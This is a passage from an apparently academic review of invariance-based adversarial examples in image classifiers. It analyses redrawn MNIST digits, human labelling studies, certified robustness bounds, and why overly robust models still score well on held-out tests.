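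Conversely, suppose a classifier f always agrees with the oracle. Define dist(x, x′) as 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Because f agrees with the oracle, inputs of the same class are at distance 0 and inputs of different classes are at distance 1, so the distance is aligned. The oracle can also reject an input as ⊥, so we have to either treat ⊥ as an additional class or consider only inputs that have a class.

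The distance in this second half of the proof does not measure the size of a change, because every legible 3 is at distance 0 from every other, however different they look. Any budget below 1 allows an attacker to use every 3 and nothing else, so robustness within that budget means classifying all 3s correctly.

The lemma is less damaging than it sounds because its definition of alignment is so strict. It requires every 3, however slanted or thick, to be closer to every other 3 than any non-3 is. No norm on pixels can satisfy this, because a minute change can turn a 3 at the edge of its class into something else, and the changed image is closer to the original than most other 3s are.

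A distance that fails this test could still be very useful if a budget around a typical training image covered much of the harmless variation before reaching another class. The lemma implies that we can't find a distance that eliminates the dilemma entirely unless we have already solved the classification problem, but it doesn't show that finding a useful distance is as hard as perfect classification.

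### Comparing the answer with the new true class

Another response is to keep the budget but change what counts as a failure. Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. both favour the "exact in the ball" error, the probability that some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

The choice of definition can greatly change how robust a model appears. Diochnos and colleagues study random strings of bits, where the true class is "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose six bits matter, but the model has learned to require those six and 24 others. The model almost always answers "no", so it is wrong on about 1 string in 64.

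An attacker has to flip about 15 bits on average to change the model's answer, but flipping about three is enough to make all six relevant bits 1. The true class is then "yes", while the model still answers "no", which is an invariance error. The model seems very robust under the usual test largely because it is so insensitive to changes in its input. Diochnos and colleagues find that FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, produces overlong rules of this kind for a large set of true rules.

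But changing the definition doesn't make imperfect classifiers safe. Diochnos and colleagues also prove that, for uniformly random strings of n bits, an attacker can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50% by flipping roughly 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits in a string of 10,000. The result holds for every classification problem on such strings, but natural images are distributed very differently.

A more practical difficulty is the lack of labels for altered inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues show that ordinary training data may not determine the correct labels. Suppose the first two bits of every training string are equal, and the true class is either the first bit or the second. Both rules fit any amount of training data perfectly. After an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules give different labels, and no model can match both. Any model therefore has an exact-in-the-ball error of at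 least 50% under one of the rules.

The network trained on digits with an identifying white dot was in a similar position, since the dot always matched the digit in its training data. Gourdeau and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the set of candidate rules is trivial, no algorithm can robustly learn every rule in it under every distribution from a reasonable number of random examples, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

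Membership queries would help, because they let the learner ask the oracle for the true class of any input it chooses. In the example, one query about a string with unequal first bits would show which rule is right. For digits, a query would mean asking people to label an altered image. But with real-valued inputs, there are infinitely many points within the budget, and Gourdeau and colleagues consider it unclear how to evaluate the error in general, even with queries.

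In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) use a more limited definition, counting a perturbation as adversarial only if the model classifies x correctly, a reference classifier (human vision, for images) gives x and the altered input the same label, and the model misclassifies the altered input. Computing error this way requires knowing whether a perturbation changes the class, but not what the new class is.

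They prove that if the reference classifier is as accurate as possible, any classifier that minimises the ordinary error plus a multiple of this adversarial error is also as accurate as possible, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If the reference makes avoidable mistakes, the trade-off returns, because the most accurate classifier no longer agrees with the reference everywhere. Their corresponding theorem for the usual definition assumes that the most accurate classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the budget around practically every input. This is close to requiring ε to be less than ε*(x), and they show that the result can fail without this assumption.

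*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* also faults the usual robust error for encouraging too much smoothness. It proposes replacing local invariance with local equivariance, under which a model's output should change along with the right answer.

### Letting the radius vary

Chowdhury and Urner (2021) still require the model's answer to be constant around each input, but they adapt the radius to the input. Their adaptive loss counts a failure if the model is wrong at x, or if its answer changes anywhere inside the largest ball around x on which the most accurate classifier's answer is constant. In the two-dimensional example, the radius would be 0.5 at (0.5, 0) and 3 at (3, 0), assuming the data extend up to the boundary.

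Since nobody knows the most accurate classifier, they propose setting the radius for each training point to at most half the distance to the nearest training point with a different label. Two balls with different labels then cannot overlap, because the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, develop this into guidance for learning algorithms.

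The estimate needs only the labelled dataset, but it can be badly wrong when the data are sparse. If the only training points are (0.5, 0) and (−2, 0), they are 2.5 apart, so each gets a radius of up to 1.25. The ball around (0.5, 0) then extends to (−0.75, 0) and forces the wrong answer at (−0.1, 0), as the fixed budget of 0.6 did.

More data can correct this by supplying closer neighbours. Chowdhury and Urner prove that if we add random points from each ball to the training set, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still becomes as accurate as possible with enough data. They prove this only for nearest-neighbour classification with definite labels, and conjecture it for other methods. Their theorem requires a number of examples that grows faster than exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it offers no practical guarantee for images with hundreds of pixels.

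More data also won't help if the altered inputs never occur naturally. Where there are no data, Chowdhury and Urner's reference classifier assigns a point to the nearer class region. A person looking at a redrawn digit might disagree, and the adaptive loss would then count the person's answer as wrong.

Sensitivity errors remain possible even with a perfectly chosen radius. The largest ball around (0.5, 0) that contains only positive points has radius 0.5, so it doesn't cover the positive point (0.5, 0.9). Adaptive radii remove the conflict between the objective and the true classes, but balls still don't fit the shape of those classes well.

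The table applies each definition at x = (0.5, 0), with a budget of 0.6 for definitions that use one. It compares the perfect classifier with an excessively invariant one, which labels a point positive whenever its first coordinate is above −0.2. For the adaptive loss, we again assume that the data extend up to the boundary.

| What counts as a failure | Perfect classifier | Excessively invariant classifier | What we need to know about the true class |
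|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer that differs from x's label | Fails | Passes | The label of x |
| Any answer that is wrong at the altered input | Passes | Fails | The label of every input within the budget |
| A wrong answer where the true class is unchanged | Passes | Passes | Whether each change alters the class |
| A change of answer within the adaptive radius | Passes | Passes | How far x is from the class boundary |

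Only the exact-in-the-ball definition detects the invariance error from this starting point. The definitions in the last two rows can detect the same error from a negative starting point. For example, moving from (−0.5, 0) to (−0.1, 0) leaves the true class negative but changes the excessively invariant classifier's output to "positive". Suggala and colleagues' definition detects this only if the data include a negative point within 0.6 of the misclassified region.

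### When the original label is still the right one

The usual definition is appropriate when an attacker corrupts a measurement without changing the thing measured. If someone tampers with a digital photograph of a cheque, the bank still wants the amount written on the paper. Diochnos and colleagues call this the "corrupted instance" view, in which the goal is to recover the true label of the original input. But a budget large enough to turn one digit into another can make this impossible, since the corrupted image may be identical to an unaltered photograph of a different cheque.

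Recent theory still uses this kind of comparison. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. The attacker perturbs the input to maximise the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome for the original input. The paper defends this as a realistic setting in which neither the attacker nor the defender knows the future outcome.

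A perfect predictor is penalised in this setting too. If the true value is always twice the input and the attacker can shift the input by 0.1, a predictor that has learned this rule exactly will be scored as off by 0.2. This is a real error if the attacker has only falsified a reading, but the prediction is correct if the quantity itself has changed.

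## Handwritten digits redrawn inside a certified radius

The argument from misaligned distances does not show whether the perturbation budgets researchers use are large enough to change an input's true class. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They redrew digits within the budgets of published defences, asked people what the new images showed, and compared their answers with the defended models' predictions.

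Jacobsen and colleagues, whose 2019 paper contains an earlier round of the same experiments, concede that MNIST is normally a poor choice for research on attacks, because nearly every pixel is close to black or white and the classes are well separated. But in 2020 it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations, and many researchers considered it close to solved. Models for photographs could resist only tiny perturbations, so any conflict between the two kinds of error would have been hard to see. MNIST is also the most favorable case for pixel distances, so if they can't separate a 3 from a 5 in its small, high-contrast pictures, they are unlikely to do better on photographs.

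### A classifier that erases the difference

A simple way to make an MNIST model robust is to turn every pixel below 0.5 black and every pixel above 0.5 white before classifying the image. This barely reduces accuracy, since most pixels are already near 0 or 1. It also cancels most ℓ∞ perturbations smaller than 0.5. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.45 or lowers a white pixel to 0.55, thresholding restores the original value, so the network receives the same image as before.

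For a purely black-and-white digit, this amounts to a certificate for every budget below 0.5, whatever network comes after the threshold. (Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels at the edges of their strokes, and those can still cross it.)

But thresholding also erases changes that turn one digit into another. Suppose someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding the missing strokes at a brightness of 0.45. A person sees a 4 with some dim strokes, but thresholding removes those strokes, so the network receives the original 1. Jacobsen and colleagues show such a pair, a 1 and a 4 that look completely different to a person but become identical after thresholding, so no later layer can distinguish them. The metamers of the fi-RevNet had the same property, but they could lie at any distance from the original image, whereas these stay within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5.

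### How the attack redraws a digit

Most defences are harder to see through than a threshold, so Tramèr and colleagues wanted altered digits that they could try on any model. Ideally they would have found the smallest change that makes people name another digit, which is the label-changing distance ε*(x). They approximated it with real digits from other classes. The ℓ0 version of the attack, starting from an 8, works as follows:

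1. Take the training images of every other digit, leaving out the 20% least typical. Make many copies of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%. These changes should leave a digit's class alone.
2. Find the copy that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the example that Tramèr and colleagues illustrate, it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group the marked pixels into clusters.
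4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give 2³ = 8 candidates.
5. Score each candidate with a generative network, which estimates how likely the image is as an example of a given digit. Use the scores to choose a candidate that has become a 3 without unnecessary changes.

In the illustrated case, only one of the three clusters mattered. One candidate failed to become a 3, another succeeded but added needless pixels at the bottom, and the best succeeded with a smaller change. Removing unnecessary clusters halved the number of altered pixels on average. The successful images differed from their originals in an average of 25.9 of 784 pixels, or about 3%.

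The ℓ∞ attack is simpler because the budget applies to each pixel separately, so the attack doesn't have to choose which pixels to change. It picks a target digit from a class that suits the starting digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel towards the target by at most ε. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel rises to 0.3 where the target has a stroke, and a white pixel falls to 0.7 where the target is black. The result is less convincing because the old digit is still brighter than the new one.

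Neither attack uses the model. Tramèr and colleagues chose this design mainly because human labels are expensive and one set of labelled images could be used to test every model. The images are therefore not the worst case for any particular model. An attacker who knew the model could try many redrawn digits and keep the ones it misclassified, which would probably lower the scores below.

### What forty people saw

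Forty people each labelled 50 unmodified digits and 50 sampled from the altered ones. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered image as a success if at least 70% of people gave it the same label and that label differed from the original.

The researchers also wanted to know what a person could do within the same perturbation limit. One of them redrew 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

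| Altered images | Budget | Share that people assigned to a new class |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | None fixed (25.9 pixels on average when successful) | 55% |
| ℓ∞, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| ℓ∞, hand-made | 0.3 | 26% |
| ℓ∞, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| ℓ∞, hand-made | 0.4 | 88% |

Limits on contrast may explain much of the jump from 26% to 88% for hand-made images. On a black background, a new stroke can be at most as bright as the budget, ε. To hide an old white stroke, the editor can lower it to 1 − ε and raise the black pixels around it to ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε. With a budget of 0.3, the old stroke still stands out more than the new one (0.4 compared with 0.3), but with a budget of 0.4 it stands out only half as much (0.2 compared with 0.4).

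The automated attack succeeded on 37% of digits at 0.4, far fewer than a person could change with the same perturbation budget.

The 55% is probably too high for a 70% threshold. Tramèr and colleagues also report that people kept the original label on 34 of the 100 ℓ0 images and reached no consensus on 18, which with 55 changed labels makes 107. Jacobsen and colleagues report 48 changed labels instead of 55, which would bring the total to 100. For the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, they report 14 changed labels in the text and 21% in the table.

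The larger numbers fit a plurality rule, which accepts the most common label even if fewer than 70% of people chose it. Tramèr and colleagues used plurality labels to score the models, and the scores also suggest that the larger numbers follow this rule. Their undefended model agreed with people on 80% of the successful ℓ0 images, which is exactly 44 out of 55 but not a whole number out of 48. By the 70% rule, the automated attacks probably changed 48% of digits under ℓ0 and 14% under ℓ∞ at 0.3.

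Forty people each labelled 50 altered images, giving 2,000 labels. Tramèr and colleagues had at least 350 altered images to cover, so each image received fewer than six labels on average, and one person's answer could decide whether an image reached 70%.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) had earlier checked whether altered digits kept their class by asking 349 people online whether images were digits and, if so, which ones. The overwhelming majority of digits altered by a sensitivity attack were still recognisable. For roughly 97% of digits, that attack needed to change at most 112 pixels (14.29% of the image). Changing fewer than a quarter as many pixels can turn a digit into a different one if someone chooses the pixels for that purpose.

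*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) is the closest thing to an independent check of the redrawing algorithm. It found that the algorithm does not label its images correctly, and used human labels instead. This fits the human study, in which most of the automated ℓ∞ images did not change class. Tramèr and colleagues' model scores don't depend on the algorithm's labels, because people supplied every label. But the finding means that nobody can safely use the algorithm to mass-produce labelled test images.

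### How published models compare

Tramèr and colleagues tested six models on the images that people had assigned to a new class. One is an undefended ResNet-18. ℓ0 Sparse uses a sparse Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") models what the images of each class look like, and Binary-ABS does the same with thresholded images. The last two models were adversarially trained, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and the other with an ℓ2 budget of 2.

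In the table, "robust" is accuracy under a separate sensitivity attack of the stated size, and "human" is accuracy on the redrawn digits, measured against human labels. For ℓ0, the sensitivity attack could change up to 25 pixels. All six models classify 99% of unmodified digits correctly.

| Model | ℓ0 robust | ℓ0 human | ℓ∞ 0.3 robust | ℓ∞ 0.3 human | ℓ∞ 0.4 robust | ℓ∞ 0.4 human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
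| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19%* | 0% | 27%* |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 0% | 56%* | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16%* |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 40% | 27%* | 1% | 5%* | 0% | 19%* |

A star means that the redrawn images exceed the budget the defence was designed for. The ℓ∞-trained model, for example, has a budget of 0.3, so its robustness claim doesn't cover changes of 0.4. The ℓ2-trained model has a budget of 2, so its claim doesn't cover the ℓ0 images, where changing 25 pixels by more than 0.5 each gives an ℓ2 distance of more than √(25 × 0.5²) = 2.5. A low starred score is still evidence of excessive invariance, but it doesn't disprove the robustness claimed for the defence.

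Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did, in all three columns. The clearest cases are the two models with high robust accuracy at 0.3, which got none of the redrawn digits right at that budget, while random guessing would get about 10%. These zeros are almost inevitable, because such robust models rarely change their predictions within that budget, and people have given all of these images a new class.

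Over all the images, the attack is more dangerous with a budget of 0.4 than with 0.3 because it changes the class of more digits. The scores make it look stronger at 0.3 because they cover only successful images. The undefended model's labels matched people's on 33% of those images at 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. An image that changes class within 0.3 has moved less far from its original, so a model is less likely to respond to the change. The larger budget adds images that needed a bigger change, and models respond to those more often.

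Scoring only the successful attacks also favours models that change their answers easily. At 0.3, people saw a new digit in 21 of the 100 images, and the ℓ∞-trained model got all 21 wrong. Most people still saw the original digit in the other 79, so the model's stability helps on those images. The undefended model may have misclassified some of them. The comparison therefore shows which models fail when the class changes, but not which one agrees with people most often over all 100 images.

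With only 21 images, some of the gaps also amount to just a few images. The undefended model's 33% is seven images and the 14% for ABS is three.

A bigger concern is how much the result depends on the undefended model. In the 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, this baseline scored 54% on the ℓ0 images and 0% on the ℓ∞ images at 0.3, compared with 80% and 33% a year later. ABS and the ℓ∞-trained model, at 58% and 56% on the ℓ0 images, would score slightly higher than the earlier baseline. No defended model could have done worse than that baseline on the ℓ∞ images, since it scored 0%.

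Among the defended models, ABS and the ℓ2-trained model have nearly the same robust accuracy under ℓ0 attacks (43% and 40%), but ABS agreed with people twice as often. The six models also differ in design, so it is hard to say how much of any gap comes from robustness.

### Raising the training budget

A better test keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the ℓ∞ budget used in training. Tramèr and colleagues did this with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Robust accuracy against perturbations of 0.3 was 0% for the model trained at 0.1, 6% at 0.2, 92% at 0.3 and 93% at 0.4.

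Human-label accuracy on the redrawn digits, however, fell as the training budget rose. The researchers found the same with ℓ1 training, which limits the sum of all pixel changes and which they used as a substitute for ℓ0. Raising the ℓ1 budget from 5 to 15 increased robust accuracy under the 25-pixel attack from 41% to 65% but reduced agreement with people on the ℓ0 images.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of published models, because it doesn't depend on one choice of baseline. Even models trained to resist perturbations smaller than 0.1 did worse on the redrawn digits than an undefended model. So training with a budget too small to change the class of most digits can still make a model more invariant at larger distances. The argument about budgets above ε*(x) doesn't cover this case, because a model that is constant within 0.1 doesn't have to be constant at 0.3.

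The benefit of the training ends almost exactly at its budget. The model trained at 0.3 had 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 but only 7% at 0.4. Yet even a model trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to digits redrawn within 0.3 or 0.4.

These two results are compatible because the attacks differ. A sensitivity attack searches for the perturbation the model handles worst, and just outside the training budget it nearly always finds one that fools the model. The redrawn digits follow a fixed path towards another digit, chosen without using the model. A model can keep its original answer along that path well beyond the budget while failing in another direction.

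Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the damage, but models trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

### The certified model

The robust accuracies so far are only upper bounds, because they come from particular attacks. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) also provided a lower bound by training a network whose stability they could prove for most MNIST digits.

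The proof uses the interval of values each pixel can take. Consider a toy network with two pixels, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.4, and two classes. The margin, which is the correct class's score minus the other class's score, is 2p₁ − p₂ + 0.5, or 1.3 for the original image. If each pixel can change by up to 0.4, p₁ can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1 and p₂ anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The margin is smallest when p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.8, where it equals 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1. This is still positive, so no perturbation within these limits can change the network's prediction.

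In a deep network, the method computes an interval for every number in one layer and uses those intervals to compute the ones in the next. It treats the numbers in a layer as independent, although they depend on the same pixels and can't all take their worst values at once, so the final intervals are wider than necessary. A positive worst-case margin against every other class proves that the prediction is stable, but a negative margin doesn't show whether it is.

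Training then increases these worst-case margins. The intervals are very loose at the start, which can make training unstable, so Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN-IBP, which combines them with a tighter bound and gradually phases that bound out.

They report verified error, the share of test images for which the proof fails. With a budget of 0.4, three versions of their largest MNIST network had verified errors of 12.06%, 12.59% and 12.74%, so each had a proof for just over 87% of test images. Each misclassified fewer than 3% of unmodified images. A 200-step sensitivity attack produced errors of about 9.5% to 10.4%. The networks' true robust accuracy, measured by original labels, must therefore lie between 87% and 91%.

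Tramèr and colleagues ran a pre-trained model from this work on all 100 of their automated images at 0.4, including those that had not changed class. The model gave 96% of them the original label, more than the certificate guaranteed, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (60% in their introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, its labels matched people's on 12%, about the same as random guessing.

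Zhang and colleagues proved that the prediction stays equal to the original label y for every image within 0.4 of a certified one, and the model behaved as proved. The proof doesn't cover whether the altered image still belongs to class y. Many of the redrawn digits no longer do, so "87% certified" does not mean "at least 87% correct under attack" here.

In fact, the certificate can be used to prove that the model is wrong. Suppose a model keeps the original label on a share R of some altered images, and people reject that label on a share v. The two groups can't both fit into the same set of images without overlapping once R + v is greater than 1, and the overlap is at least

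R + v − 1.

The model is wrong on every image in the overlap, because it gives a label that people reject.

For the automated images, R is 0.96 and v is 0.37, so the model must be wrong on between 33% and 41% of them. It reaches the upper limit if it is wrong on all 37 images with a new class and on four others. Its agreement with people must therefore lie between 59% and 67%, a range that includes both reported figures.

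For the hand-made images, v is 0.88. If the certificate covers 87% of their originals, as it does for the whole test set, the model must be wrong on at least 75% of the hand-made images. We can calculate this minimum from the certificate and the human labels without running the model. The model was actually wrong on 88%, as it would be if it had kept the original label on all 50.

With only fifty images, the agreement rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 24% from sampling error alone. One author drew all of them to change the class, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often such images occur in practice. They are still a fair test of the guarantee, because a certificate for a budget of 0.4 covers every image within that distance, including those drawn on purpose.

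A budget of 0.4 is large, but the bound is already nontrivial at 0.3. The best network that Zhang and colleagues trained had a verified error of 7.02% at that distance, so R is about 0.93. The automated attack changed the plurality label of 21% of digits within the same budget. If those digits are typical of the test set, the network must be wrong on at least 14% of the redrawn images, or at least 7% if we count only the labels that 70% of people agreed on.

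## Why a classifier can be too robust and still score well

The certified digit networks misclassify fewer than 3% of ordinary digits, even though they must be wrong on many digits redrawn to change their class. This is puzzling because a network whose output stays the same when the class changes should lose accuracy somewhere. Tramèr and colleagues ask separately how such a model can fit its training data and why it then does well on unseen test images.

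### Fitting the training data

Training with too large a budget teaches the model wrong labels just across the class boundary, but this does not lower training accuracy if no training image lies there. A conflict arises only when two training images with different labels are close together.

Tramèr and colleagues state the condition that no two training images with different labels are within ε of each other. This is necessary but not sufficient for complete robustness on the training set, which requires such images to be more than 2ε apart so that the regions of radius ε around them don't overlap.

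A gap of that size is also enough. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a classifier that picks the class with the closest member. Suppose the classes are at least 0.8 apart and an attacker moves an image by 0.3. The image is now at most 0.3 from its own class and at least 0.5 from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

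They also measured the gaps in four image collections, using the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. Two of the collections are SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes. The figures for these two exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images.

| Collection | Usual budget | Smallest gap | Average gap | Average gap with random labels |
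|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

In every dataset, the smallest gap between images with different labels is more than twice the usual perturbation budget. On MNIST, a model could classify every training image correctly under all perturbations up to about 0.368. At a budget of 0.4, at least one pair of images must conflict. Only images with a gap below 0.8 are affected, and they make up at most about 5% of the total, because no gap can exceed 1 and the average is 0.990.

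Yang and colleagues used these measurements to argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy. This seems right for budgets like those in the table. But both scores use the original labels, so the argument doesn't show that a robust classifier labels the altered images correctly.

### The nearest image and the class boundary

The gaps are large compared with the budgets, but the distance to the nearest collected image of another class is only an upper limit on the distance needed to change the label, because an uncollected image of that class may be much closer. The nearest collected MNIST digit of another class is typically 0.99 away, yet people saw a new digit in most of the hand-redrawn images at a distance of only 0.4.

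The difference arises because nearly every pixel in MNIST is black or white, so two digits are almost 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance if even a single pixel is white in one and black in the other. A 3 with its strokes dimmed and the strokes of a 5 showing faintly would lie between the two classes, but MNIST has no such images. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large set of centred, straightened, black-and-white digits might not contain the digits they redrew.

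The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the gaps again. On CIFAR-10 the average gap barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476, although the labels no longer meant anything. The typical gap there seems to depend on how thinly the photographs are spread through the space of possible images, and very little on where the classes meet. Yang and colleagues emphasise the smallest gaps, which shrank much more (from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST). Those depend on the few most similar pairs of images in each collection, which random labels can place in different classes.

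Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns every image a class could produce, while their measurements cover only collected samples. Their nearest-class classifier is an example of the problem when applied to the collected digits alone. Its answer stays the same when any training digit is changed by up to 0.36, so if someone redraws one as a different digit within that distance, the classifier will misclassify it.

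### Why the invariance carries over to new images

Fitting the training data robustly doesn't guarantee robustness on new data. Yang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. Its robust accuracy was about 93% on its training images but 44% on test images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the drop was only two or three percentage points.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an ordinary learning algorithm reaches 100% test accuracy. Yet it proves that the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm, averaged over the family, is below 51%, barely better than guessing. So the separation between classes can't by itself explain why overly robust digit models work on new digits.

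Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the digits must contain overly robust features, which are properties that predict the label in the dataset and survive changes large enough to alter the true class. Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. An 8 takes a lot of ink, so a high count in MNIST is evidence for an 8, although people can also write an 8 with thin strokes. An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 hardly affects the count, for the same reason it hardly affects a thresholded image. They give no measurements for this feature, so it is only a plausible candidate. The white dot in shiftMNIST would also qualify, since it predicts the digit in training and a change of 0.4 can't hide it.

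Held-out tests don't catch a model that relies on such a feature. Researchers normally take the test images from the same collection as the training images, so the feature predicts the label equally well in both.

### A task where everything can be calculated

To study this exactly, Tramèr and colleagues constructed an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. If z is the class, each input has d + 2 features:

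- x₁ = z/2, so it is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class;
- x₂ is 1 or −1, and equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2;
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are weak features, each following a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The number k measures how much irrelevant variation there is. In the real world, k might be 100, in which case x₂ matches the true class 50.5% of the time. People who assemble datasets tend to throw out odd cases, which reduces k to 1 + α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the true class about 95.5% of the time. We can also assume that 1% of the recorded labels are wrong.

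The proof about the most accurate classifier needs a small repair. In the published version, label errors occur at random after the features are set. x₁ then contains all the information the features carry about the label, so no classifier can be more accurate than one that uses x₁ alone. The proof works if x₂ and the weak features follow the recorded label y instead of z, even in the 1% of cases where y contradicts x₁. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) sets up the original task this way, as do the calculations below.

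The first example is a classifier that returns the sign of x₂. Since x₂ is 1 or −1, no change of up to 0.99 can alter its sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy is the same as its ordinary accuracy, 95.5%. But an attacker can change the true class by moving x₁ by slightly more than 0.5. The attacker flips the sign of x₁ when it matches that of x₂, and leaves the input alone when the signs differ, because the classifier is then already wrong. The classifier therefore disagrees with the oracle on every attacked input.

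The most accurate classifier uses all the features. Because they are independent once we know the label, it can add up the evidence from each, measured in log-odds:

score = 4.60 · sign(x₁) + 3.04 · sign(x₂) + (1.82/√d) · (x₃ + … + x_{d+2}).

The classifier answers +1 if the score is positive. The first two weights are ln(0.99/0.01) and ln(0.955/0.045), and 1.82 is 2/1.1, which comes from comparing the two normal distributions. The classifier is right about 99.4% of the time, compared with 99% for x₁ alone, so the other features improve accuracy.

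The weak features also make the classifier fragile. Suppose the true class is +1 and an attacker lowers every weak feature by ε. The score falls by 1.82 · √d · ε, which is 18.2 when ε = 10/√d. Before the attack, the score averages at most 4.60 + 3.04 + 1.82 = 9.46, and the weak features make it vary with a standard deviation of 1.9. Neither figure depends on d. After the attack, the average is below −8.7, more than four standard deviations under zero, so the classifier is wrong almost every time. Raising every weak feature by ε has the same effect on the other class.

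The required change is therefore of order d^(−1/2). It is 0.1 with 10,000 weak features and 0.01 with a million, whereas a change smaller than 0.5 can't alter the true class.

The table compares these two classifiers with one that uses only x₁, for 10,000 weak features.

| Features used | Accuracy on cleaned data | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Robust accuracy at 0.99 | Agreement with true class at 0.99 |
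|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.4% | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| x₁ only | 99% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| x₂ only | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

A researcher who set the budget at 0.4 would choose the classifier that follows the true class. With a budget of 0.99, the same researcher would choose the one that uses x₂, and a held-out test on cleaned data would raise no alarm. Testing on uncleaned inputs would, because x₂ is little better than a coin toss there. (The classifier that uses all the features would also suffer, falling to about 64%.)

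The task also reproduces the misleadingly large gaps between images of different classes. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs of different classes typically differ by nearly 6 in at least one of those features, although the class boundary is only 0.5 away.

### What the label errors do

The result about the most accurate classifier depends on label errors, unlike the result about x₂. If x₁ always matched the recorded label, the best classifier would give it infinite weight, ignore everything else, and resist any change below 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues call the errors a technicality and suggest making x₁ hard to learn instead. That seems closer to real images, where the shape of a digit determines its class but a network may not extract it perfectly.

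Tsipras and colleagues quantify the effect in their version, where the strong feature matches the label with probability p. They prove that if the attacker can shift each weak feature by twice its mean, a classifier with an ordinary error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. As p approaches 1, this bound rises above 100% and no longer restricts robust accuracy.

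Yang and colleagues object that real images differ from this artificial task. The task's classes overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution has no outer edge, whereas they measured clear gaps between collected images of different classes. This is a fair objection to treating the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as inevitable, but it doesn't affect the result about x₂, which concerns a classifier that already scores high on both.

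### Randomising what should not matter

If a model relies on x₂ because x₂ happens to predict the label in cleaned data, randomising x₂ during training can break that connection. Only x₁ would then be useful, and no model could be both accurate and robust beyond 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues tried the equivalent on MNIST, where small rotations and shifts should not change a digit's class.

The training attack first rotated and shifted each digit, then added ℓ∞ noise within a bound between 0 and 0.4. For every training digit, it sampled ten rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent from each, and kept the result that was hardest for the model. The test attack tried every combination of rotation and shift, with 100 steps for each.

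Robustness became harder to learn as the budget grew. From 0.25 upwards, training failed to converge unless the researchers started at 0.2 and raised the budget by 0.05 every five epochs (passes through the training data). We would expect this if large budgets force contradictory labels. The attack on the redrawn digits also starts from rotated and shifted training digits, so the augmented model has to handle images close to those that people read differently.

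Augmentation narrowed the gap to an undefended model on digits redrawn within 0.4, but did not close it for large budgets. Rotations and shifts may leave too many overly robust features in place. For example, they barely change the number of bright pixels, so a model could still use the amount of ink to recognize an 8. Removing every such feature by augmentation would require knowing all of them in advance.

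### Fragile features and the other kind of error

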